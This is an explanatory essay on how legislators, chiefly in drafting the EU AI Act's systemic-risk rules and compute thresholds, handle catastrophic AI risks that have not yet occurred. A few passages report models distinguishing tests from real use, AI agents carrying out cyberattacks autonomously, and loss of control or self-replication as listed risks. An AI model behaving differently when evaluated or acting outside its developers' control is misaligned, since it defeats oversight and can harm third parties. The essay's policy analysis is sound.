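# Speculative catastrophic risks in the drafting of AI legislation

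## What lawmakers must decide about a harm that has not yet happened

Several legislatures have required developers of the most capable AI models to prepare for disasters that no such model had caused when drafting began. The rules usually cover large cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, which means a model acting outside its developer's or user's direction in a way they cannot readily stop. The European Union included such rules in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The United Kingdom has published official estimates of the risks but has no such statute. Bills are before the US Congress.

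A drafter legislating in 2023 against an AI-enabled attack on a power grid would have had to specify what the law covered, whom it bound and what it required of them. No such attack had occurred, nobody could measure its probability, and the models that might one day make it feasible did not yet exist.

### Risk, uncertainty and a short record

Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty. A risk has known odds, so an insurer with records of a million house fires can price coverage for the next one. Under uncertainty, people can describe the outcome but have no sound basis for estimating its odds. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which presupposes that the harm has a probability. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk", the Act's category for the dangers of the most capable models, stands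 in for what nobody yet knows about them. Systemic risk in finance has a documented history that includes the 2008 mortgage crisis, whereas Carey describes the systemic risks of AI models as speculative and diffuse. Carey objects to the concept but still thinks regulation is essential.

Lawmakers who call a harm speculative are describing the current evidence, but to call it impossible they would need to know of a barrier, such as a step that no model will ever manage or a material that no attacker can get. Cyberattacks show how quickly a harm can stop being speculative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence published before December 2025 and found no report of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from end to end. The nearest case was an intrusion in which one developer said its models had automated 80–90% of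 the effort. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, who chairs the report, described part of its contents as concerns that "were only theoretical until this year". By that September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he spoke of uncontrolled AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own.

The absence of any such disaster by 2023 was some evidence of safety, but how much depends on the length of the record. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of the grid attack at 1 in 20 each year, an optimist puts it at 1 in 1,000, and a legislator thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right. The pessimist gives a year without an attack a 95% chance and the optimist gives it 99.9%, so after one such year the legislator's credence in the pessimist's estimate should fall from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999), or about 48.7%.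 It should be 46% after three years without an attack and 38% after ten, so even a decade without one would leave the pessimist's estimate plausible.

Even that calculation makes the record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that the hazard stays the same from year to year, while AI models are becoming more capable. Bengio and colleagues report that over 2025, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour. A year without a catastrophe from weak models is poor evidence about stronger ones. Carey cites Charles Perrow, who wrote in his study of nuclear power that society had not given the plants "enough time to express themselves", and thinks the same is true of AI.

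Testing can partly substitute for a track record, but a test usually provides evidence about only one step in the chain of events that would lead to a catastrophe. In the final of a US government competition, one AI system found 77% of the software vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Bengio and colleagues describe obstacles to completing the whole chain. In long attack sequences, AI systems issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation and cannot recover from simple errors, and someone trying to make a biological weapon still needs equipment and controlled materials. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence of safety.

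### The evidence dilemma and three ways of deciding

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of policymakers who must decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks. If they act early, they may entrench useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur before any safeguards are in place. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

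Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. The science is immature, so even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Developers also know things about their models that they do not disclose, including training data and the results of internal tests. Two other conditions make the dilemma worse. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties. Legislation also takes years, while the capabilities of the best systems change from month to month. The report makes no policy recommendations, which leaves legislators to choose among three main options.

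A precautionary legislator acts when nobody can rule out the harm. AI companies have reasoned this way about their own products. In 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high capability" models to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, calling this a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model crossing a threshold for help with weapons. This approach appeals to legislatures when a mistake would be irreversible.

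But the precautionary principle could apply to almost any harm, since few can be ruled out, and precautions can cause harm too. The grid's engineers want a model that finds weaknesses in control software so they can patch them. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions on the cyber uses of AI could slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security. A precautionary rule drafted with only the attacker in mind might leave the grid easier to attack, and the principle gives lawmakers no way to weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of weaker defenses.

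Lawmakers can decide whether to impose a duty by weighing its expected costs against its benefits. The expected yearly loss from an event is its yearly probability multiplied by the damage it would do, and a duty is worth imposing if it reduces that loss by more than it costs, including forgone benefits. EU law on medical devices already works partly in this way, since a manufacturer may show that a device's benefits outweigh a remaining risk, but for devices there is evidence from trials and patient records.

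Suppose a pessimist and an optimist disagree about how likely a grid attack is. An attack would cause $10 billion in damage, and a proposed testing duty would cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of an attack (all three figures are invented for illustration). On the pessimist's odds of 5% a year, the expected loss is $500 million a year, the duty saves $250 million of it, and the legislature should pass it. On the optimist's odds of 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $10 million and the duty saves $5 million, a twentieth of its cost. The method is sound in both cases, but the answer depends entirely on the probability of an attack, which ten years without one would hardly settle. An analyst can also calculate how likely an attack must be for the duty to cover its cost, in this case 2% a year, which at least clarifies what the two disagree about.

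A legislature that takes the evidence-first approach requires companies to produce the missing evidence and holds off on demanding particular safeguards. Companies must report incidents, publish how they assess dangers, and not punish whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers across the world agree, recommends that policymakers establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, but consider it too early to judge how useful they are. A reporting duty costs comparatively little, and a legislature that finds it pointless can repeal it without having blocked any product.

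Collecting evidence helps only if it arrives early enough for the legislature to act before the harm occurs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an interim update because a yearly review of the science could not keep up, and parliaments are slower than reviewers. Some decisions also cannot wait for the next report, because once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, nobody can recall them.

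This objection is more serious for some harms than for others. Intrusions into computer networks vary in size, and regulators can learn from records of small ones before a large one occurs. An engineered pandemic might not be preceded by smaller incidents, so the first reportable event could be the catastrophe itself. The case for waiting while collecting evidence is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and drafters have reason to treat the two differently. A single statute can combine both approaches, with reporting duties for most dangers and firm safeguards for those whose first incident could be catastrophic.

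### What the text has to settle

Drafters have to make the same six choices whichever approach the legislature prefers. The first is which harms to name. A closed list (attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, loss of control) shows companies which harms the law covers, but it omits any that nobody foresaw. An open formula can cover unforeseen harms, but companies can't be sure what it includes. Carey objects that the EU's open category leaves model providers to work out what the risk consists of.

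Lawmakers must also decide how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. They can set the threshold in deaths, injuries or dollars, and the figure they choose determines whether a six-hour blackout is a catastrophe or an ordinary accident covered by other law. If the threshold is very high, the law will exclude events from which a regulator might have learned.

Likelihood is harder to specify because there are no measured odds on which to base a figure, so drafters use words instead. A duty may apply to harms that are probable, reasonably foreseeable, or conceivable, and the choice of word decides who gets the benefit of the doubt when experts disagree.

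The drafter must also specify which models the law covers and what their developers have to do. The duties range from publishing a plan, to testing and reporting incidents, to installing safeguards or withholding a model from release. Finally, the drafter must decide who can change these rules later. If only the legislature can amend them, they become outdated between sessions. The AI Act lets the European Commission adjust its technical thresholds by delegated act, which is quicker but gives officials a partly political decision.

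### General-purpose models and training compute

Deciding which models to cover is hard because the models in question have no fixed use. The AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models". Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* defines such a model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. GPT-5 is one of these models, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around such models. A rule for medical devices can start from the device's purpose, but the same general-purpose model helps the grid engineer, the student and the intruder. A drafter who wants to cover the most dangerous models therefore needs to sort them by some other property.

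Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. For language models of the usual design there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that it processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. About two (one multiplication and one addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four occur when the training procedure calculates how to correct the error.

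Training a model with 280 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model a quarter of the size reaches the same total with four times the data, so a compute threshold does not limit model size.

Published figures match the formula closely. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 280 billion parameters and 7.1 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 1.19 × 10²⁵. An example from the Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which also matches. That is just below 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose. A developer can also calculate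 compute from the hardware, by multiplying the hours its chips ran by the operations they performed per hour.

The figure appeals to drafters because a developer can work it out from its own plans before training starts, and because nobody has to agree on what a dangerous capability is or how to test for one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission preferred a single threshold that developers can estimate over a list of tasks or capabilities.

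Training compute measures what went into a model, but it has become a weaker guide to what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues point to inference-time scaling, in which a developer improves results by letting a finished model perform more computation on each question, none of which counts towards a training threshold. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A model could therefore stay below a threshold written for its larger predecessors and still match them on the tasks that worried the drafter.

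## How systemic risk entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 had no compute threshold, no chapter on general-purpose models and no category of systemic risk. National governments and the European Parliament argued about general-purpose AI for two years before the threshold and the category came up in the autumn of 2023. On 8 December they reached a political agreement on both.

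An EU law of this kind begins as a Commission proposal. The Council, which represents the national governments, and the elected Parliament each agree on their own version, and the three institutions then negotiate a final text in trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months. The country holding this presidency drafts the Council's compromises, so Slovenia, France, Czechia and Spain were each responsible for the text during their terms.

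### A law about intended uses

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring, and to impose strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment. Most other AI would face no obligations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected 5–15% of AI applications to count as high-risk and used the figure to answer critics who feared overregulation of a young market.

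Under this scheme a CV-screening tool is high-risk because employers use it to choose staff, whatever model it runs on. The company selling the tool would have nearly all the duties. The proposal required little of the firm that trained the model, though a recital said suppliers of components, including "pre-trained models", should cooperate with the seller as appropriate. Kutterer thinks the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, each trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed the seller could obtain whatever information it needed.

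The evidence behind the proposal also concerned products with a settled use. The executive summary of the European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* calls AI an "emerging general-purpose technology", but it attributes the dangers to "certain AI systems" and divides them into risks to safety and security and risks to fundamental rights. Neither category excludes a catastrophe, but the proposal ranked uses by risk and so had no place for a model without a settled use.

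### General-purpose systems in the Council

Governments noticed this gap a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed a new Article 52a that would have excluded general-purpose systems from the Act. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), from the think tank Open Future, reproduces the recital, which gives translation, image recognition and question answering as examples and states that such systems have no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense. Releasing one would therefore trigger no duties. A company that sold the system under its own name for a high-risk use, or built it into a high-risk product, would become the legal provider and be responsible for the whole system. The original developer would still have no duties, even if nobody else could inspect the training data or retrain the model.

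France reversed this six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, deleted Article 52a and replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c, drafted by the French presidency. If a general-purpose system might serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity. The important change was a rule that any mention of a system's intended purpose in those requirements be read as its possible use, so a developer could no longer avoid them by having no purpose in mind.

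However, Article 4b had a large exemption. It did not apply to providers who ruled out every high-risk use in the instructions, as long as they acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Providers who noticed "statistically significant trends of market misuse" would have to act against them. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt altogether.

The French presidency justified these articles as necessary for a "fair sharing of responsibilities" between the firms that train AI systems and the firms that build on them. Severe misuse was not part of its reasoning, and the articles would hardly have covered it, because the high-risk list named sensitive but lawful uses. A model's ability to help an intruder write malware would not have triggered any duties.

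The Czech presidency kept the principle that the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but postponed the details. Under the position that the Council adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, the Commission would decide later, by implementing act, how the requirements would apply. Kutterer sees this as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging. Developers could still avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

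Software companies would have preferred the Slovenian solution. In a 2022 statement, BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, argued that covering general-purpose AI would "directly counter the main objective of the AI Act", and pointed out that the Commission's own impact assessment had rejected a law covering all AI. OpenAI argued more narrowly to EU officials that year that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. Both arguments imply that the danger lies in how AI is applied, a position that two European start-ups took up a year later.

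### ChatGPT and the Parliament's article

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament had worked more slowly than the Council and could still change its own text.

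In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* describes the response from members of Parliament, and quotes the letter's warning about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. The lawmakers included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. They agreed that the matter was urgent and shared some of the letter's concerns, but rejected its more alarmist statements. They also promised rules within the AI Act for this kind of model. Their response is the best contemporary record of the two men's views on severe risk before the trilogues.

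The Future of Life Institute also worked on the text. According to one of its newsletters, its president, Max Tegmark, had spoken to a German think tank about how Europe should treat powerful models. Gstrein and colleagues cite a position paper in which the institute asked negotiators to put foundation models and generative AI under the single heading of general-purpose AI. The final Act does this, but others wanted it too, so the match is weak evidence of the institute's influence.

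Parliament's Article 28b covered all "foundation models", a term coined at Stanford in 2021, whatever their possible uses. The French draft had covered pre-trained models only if they might serve a high-risk use. As Kutterer summarises Parliament's text, developers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of copyrighted training material. The article made no distinction by size, so the developers of a small academic language model would have had the same duties as the developers of GPT-4.

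Press coverage focused on ordinary harms. When MEPs voted to advance the draft on 11 May, *MEPs push to bring chatbots like ChatGPT in line* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) led with safeguards against content illegal under EU law. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*.

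Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German Christian Democrat member Axel Voss, has given an insider's account of why Parliament wanted the article. In his 2024 slides, *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, he calls the original Act "conceptually not designed to cover GPAI models" (general-purpose AI). He argues that, left unchanged, it would have freed large American developers from any burden, while their European customers faced heavy fines without the information they needed to comply. Zenner was recalling a debate in which he had taken a side, but his account agrees with the documents of the time, in which both institutions repeatedly discussed the division of labour between developers and their customers.

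Catastrophic risk was meanwhile becoming an accepted subject in Brussels. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. Two weeks later Parliament debated the Act, and *EU AI Act passed Plenary vote, and X-risk was a main topic* describes a surprising number of speakers raising the open letters and existential risk. The post is one viewer's impression, and it gets the year of the Commission's proposal wrong. If the impression is right, the speeches had little effect on the text, because the article that members adopted the next day still had its list of conventional harms.

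Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September. She used it to argue for a global framework and an international expert panel on AI, and urged negotiators to finish the Act quickly. The statement shows that well-informed people were worried, but it doesn't estimate how likely extinction is or explain how it would happen. Drafters could therefore cite it as a reason to act quickly, but couldn't use it to define the risk.

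### A tier for the most capable models

In October 2023, the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems through their high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted to regulate every foundation model. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, outlined a compromise in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 17 October. It would place transparency duties on all foundation models and extra duties on "very capable" foundation models and on general-purpose systems with very many users.

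Developers of very capable models would have to assess and mitigate risks, submit to independent compliance checks, and let outside experts attack the model to find weaknesses (red-teaming). A new AI Office would vet the experts and could, as a last resort, suspend a model.

In this note, the presidency gave systemic risk as the reason for the extra tier. Its two examples were "risk to life or public health at large" and harm to democratic processes through massive disinformation. It cited no incident, test or study of either. It argued instead that the most advanced models might have capabilities that nobody yet fully understood, and that knowledge of their systemic risks was "still evolving". For that reason it proposed that developers meet in a forum, discuss good practice and draw up a voluntary code.

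In the note, the presidency did draw on research for a different question, how to recognise a very capable model. No reliable method existed for predicting or measuring capability, so the presidency proposed training compute as a stand-in, while warning that the idea came from "very recent research" on language models alone. It gave no figure for the threshold, which was to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A developer could rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold was very capable, and the AI Office could, in exceptional cases, add a model below it.

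Kutterer credits the compute proposal to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and cites a July 2023 paper that suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as one simple cut-off for potentially dangerous capabilities. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The idea thus reached Brussels from a small, overlapping community of safety researchers and the largest developers. It suited both groups because it concentrated the rules on a few frontier models and spared the rest.

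Negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, the lowest would have covered a model with 1 billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens, which a well-funded university group could train. The highest would have exempted every model then on the market, as far as outsiders could estimate.

### Three governments object

In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how AI is applied rather than in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers broke their commitments.

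Europe's two best-known developers of large language models had an obvious interest in this position. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, both wanted lawmakers to regulate products instead of models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it while arguing publicly against the stricter text. The companies and their governments clearly agreed, but it is much harder to show that the companies caused the agreement. Both governments also had their own industrial reasons to want a European competitor to the American laboratories.

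The paper restated the view behind the 2021 proposal. It argued that if harm depends on use, a duty on the model burdens harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and that those who apply the model know more about its context than the developer does. This argument is persuasive for recruitment software but weaker when an intruder asks a model to find flaws in a control system, because the only company applying the model may then be the one that trained it.

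The presidency's next compromise, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (28 November 2023), replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and, in the presidency's words, contained "only very limited obligations". It dropped the vetted outside testers. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice, which resembled the three governments' proposal, but the text still legally required them to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Developers who declined the code would have to satisfy the Commission by other means.

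This draft was also the first to define systemic risk, as a risk specific to the most capable models that could gravely harm "products, capital and services" or society at large. Such risks included dangers to national security and public health. The draft classed a model as systemic because its outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it. It presumed that a model was highly capable if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that it had wide reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users.

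### From November to the December deal

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the 6 December draft that went to the final trilogue, lowered the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP and removed the presumption based on business users. Both had been in the version governments saw eight days earlier. The new draft added a requirement that developers of systemic models carry out adversarial testing. Only those developers would have to perform model evaluation, which the November text had required of every general-purpose developer. The Commission would be able to change the threshold by delegated act, a procedure that Parliament preferred and that gave governments less control than the implementing acts they had wanted.

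The new threshold determined whether the rules would apply to anyone at the outset. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is a fifth of the November threshold and twice the December one. The draft gives no reason for the change.

Zenner's slides show that the category was still fluid. They list eleven models that he thinks would probably have counted as systemic when he wrote about the subject in 2023, including GPT-4, Meta's LLaMa and DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventeenth of the threshold that negotiators chose. Zenner, an experienced insider, evidently had a much wider group in mind than the compute rule selects.

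A recital in the December draft mentions specific catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence also lists discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The drafters attributed the list to "international approaches". The phrase about control comes from the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the rest repeats, nearly word for word, a code of conduct that the G7 governments had issued two days earlier.

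The most direct official statement of severe AI risk in the drafting record borrows its language from diplomatic texts that were about five weeks old. The governments that wrote those texts had consulted scientists and developers, so the borrowing does not make the statement wrong. But nobody attached evidence to the individual risks, which varied greatly in how much evidence they had. Kutterer compares the category with the risks that OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, including weapons proliferation and cybersecurity. Most of those risks had already appeared in smaller models. The danger newly observed in GPT-4 came from connecting it to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to what its safeguards blocked. Self-replication remained hypothetical.

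Negotiators closed the deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. The same tired negotiators had to settle the rules on both general-purpose AI and police use of facial recognition, which were among the most controversial subjects. The institutions had no text to publish when the talks ended, and Kutterer's analysis of 12 January 2024 still relied on a leaked draft.

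### Where the word "systemic" came from

In financial regulation, systemic risk means the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others connected to it, as when a bank's collapse brings down its creditors. The EU had already applied the term to technology in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections.

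The negotiators borrowed rules as well as the word from EU laws on digital platforms. Kutterer observes that the AI Act copies the Digital Services Act's two-level structure, with general duties for all and heavier ones for a few, and takes the right to rebut a designation from the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for dominant platforms. The October note set its thresholds for widely used AI systems at 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, the same figures as in the Digital Markets Act. The presidency modelled its vetted testers on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content to platforms. In November it proposed that a platform already managing its risks under the Digital Services Act should generally count as complying with the AI Act for models built into its service.

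There was little experience of assessing systemic risk when the presidency applied the concept to AI. Platforms had submitted their first systemic risk assessments only weeks earlier, at the end of August 2023, and Kutterer finds no common method for defining such a risk. Researchers did not agree on the meaning either. Gstrein and colleagues summarise a 2023 report in which Maham and Küspert classify the concentration of power in a few companies, social disruption and ideological uniformity as systemic risks, and put cyberattacks in a separate category.

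The presidency introduced the term "systemic risk" without explaining why it chose "systemic" over "catastrophic" or "existential", so any account of the motive is an inference. The legal basis probably mattered, because the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and a risk to "products, capital and services" suits that power better than a risk of human extinction. Officials also had institutions and procedures for systemic risk, while no EU law on technology offered a model for regulating existential risk.

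There was also a political reason to write "systemic" rather than "existential". Kutterer describes a fierce dispute in 2023 between people worried about future catastrophes and people who thought such talk distracted from discrimination and other present harms. In his slides, Zenner traces many fears about AI to television and to hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence, which places his office nearer the second group, but he also supports extra duties for the most powerful models. The word "systemic" allowed both sides to vote for the same article without first settling their disagreement, as "existential" would have required.

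The resulting definition is circular. A model belongs in the systemic tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Kutterer calls the structure tautological and expects developers to exploit it by contesting their designation. She also asks what happens when a danger that smaller models already pose grows to a systemic scale, because a strict reading of "specific to" would exclude it.

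The platform law also influenced the Act's definition of systemic risk. Harm on a platform depends on the size of the audience. A Commission study of Russian disinformation, described by Kutterer, considered severity as well, so that worse content counted as systemic at a smaller audience. In the December draft, a systemic risk had to have both a significant effect on the market "due to its reach" and foreseeable negative effects on health, safety or society. That definition might have excluded a model with few customers, even though an engineered pathogen needs only one capable user. The final Act, as quoted in Zenner's slides, replaces "and" with "or", so foreseeable harm is enough even if the model lacks great reach. This change, made after the political deal, was one of the more important edits of the negotiation for catastrophic misuse.

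### Rules without an impact assessment

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal review body, gave the 2021 impact assessment a positive opinion only on its second review, in *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*. The rules for general-purpose AI appear never to have had their own assessment. The Council's notes of October and November 2023 refer to none, and the 2021 assessment could not have covered them because the proposal it analysed had no such rules.

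In their 2016 agreement on law-making, Parliament and Council undertook to assess their own substantial amendments when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". That leaves the judgement to them, so the obligation described in Zenner's slides is a little overstated. The lack of an assessment also does not by itself make the rules invalid. In a Czech challenge to the firearms directive, the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2019 that the legislature may in particular circumstances proceed without one if it has enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate.

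There was no official estimate of how many developers the systemic-risk tier would cover, what compliance would cost them or how much it would reduce risk. Kutterer thinks the rules burden a few companies and benefit everyone who builds on their models, which is plausible, but she also warns that supervising advanced models will take substantial resources. The compute threshold changed by a factor of ten in eight days, with no published comparison of the two figures.

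An assessment could not have supplied the missing probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that the Commission offered no specific method for calculating risk even for ordinary AI systems, either in the 2021 assessment or in its later guidelines. But an assessment could have compared thresholds, estimated the cost of the duties and shown how likely a disaster would have to be for those duties to be worthwhile. Critics, who had only a leaked draft and a number, could then have disputed particular assumptions.

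Zenner criticises how the Act was made more than how it treats general-purpose models. He says power struggles and disregard for the EU's own law-making standards led to overlapping laws and confused enforcement, and he also faults the vague definitions in Article 3. But he thinks the Act does well to share burdens between developers and their customers. His criticism fits the documents, which show that the negotiators knew whom they wanted to regulate well before they could define the risks. The December draft left it to a code of practice to identify the "type and nature" of the systemic risks, and invited the models' developers to help write the code.

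## What the EU Act and its code of practice require

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for "providers" of general-purpose models (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The rules for the most capable models are based on the Act's definition of systemic risk. The law presumes that models above a compute threshold pose such a risk, and their providers must notify the Commission and deal with the dangers. Most of the practical detail is in the code of practice, which the negotiators of December 2023 left for later.

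### Systemic risk, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public health, safety or security, or society as a whole, and must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

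The Act defines risk by probability and severity, so a systemic risk should have both, but the Act sets no minimum for either. It is therefore unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance of an engineered pandemic or a one-in-ten chance of a week-long power cut would count as a systemic risk.

The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" ties the risk to whatever the most advanced models can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that the Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase. Suppose that in 2025 only three models could find flaws in power-grid software well enough to help an attacker, and that by 2027 fifty could, most of them far behind the leaders. On a strict reading, the danger would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, so it would no longer count as systemic,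 even though more people would have access to the capability.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives one reason to accept this. It says the class of systemic models may change over time to reflect "potential societal adaptation" as well as technical progress. By 2027, for example, the grid's engineers might have fixed the flaws. But under the definition, the class can change whether or not anyone has adapted, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

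Because the definition refers to the EU market, a mass-casualty attack counts as systemic through its effect on commerce. Any such attack in Europe would have that effect, so the condition excludes little. The "value chain" runs from the developer to the companies that build products on its model and then to their customers. This wording fits a flaw that spreads from one model to a thousand products well, but it is a poor fit for a lone attacker using the developer's own chatbot, because no other company is involved. The Act's recitals make it fairly clear that the drafters meant to cover that case too.

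### Foreseeing an event without a precedent

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" allows the Act to cover harms that have never happened, because it requires neither a precedent nor a stated probability. On an ordinary reading, it covers what an informed developer could anticipate from the knowledge available at the time. Article 3(13) also uses the phrase without explaining it, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" partly by reference to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

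The pessimist and the optimist disagree about the chance of an AI-enabled grid attack, but both can describe how it would happen. If a harm is "reasonably foreseeable" whenever a sensible person can describe how it could happen, they should agree that this one qualifies. If "reasonably" excludes remote possibilities, the optimist could leave the attack out. The Act does not settle which reading is correct or how remote a possibility must be to be excluded, so their disagreement about the chance of an attack becomes a disagreement about how to interpret the Act.

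The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page begins with broad categories of risk, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It then lists the specific dangers already named in the December draft, including loss of control. Another is that models could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A third is offensive cyber capabilities, which include help with discovering vulnerabilities, exploiting them and running an operation.

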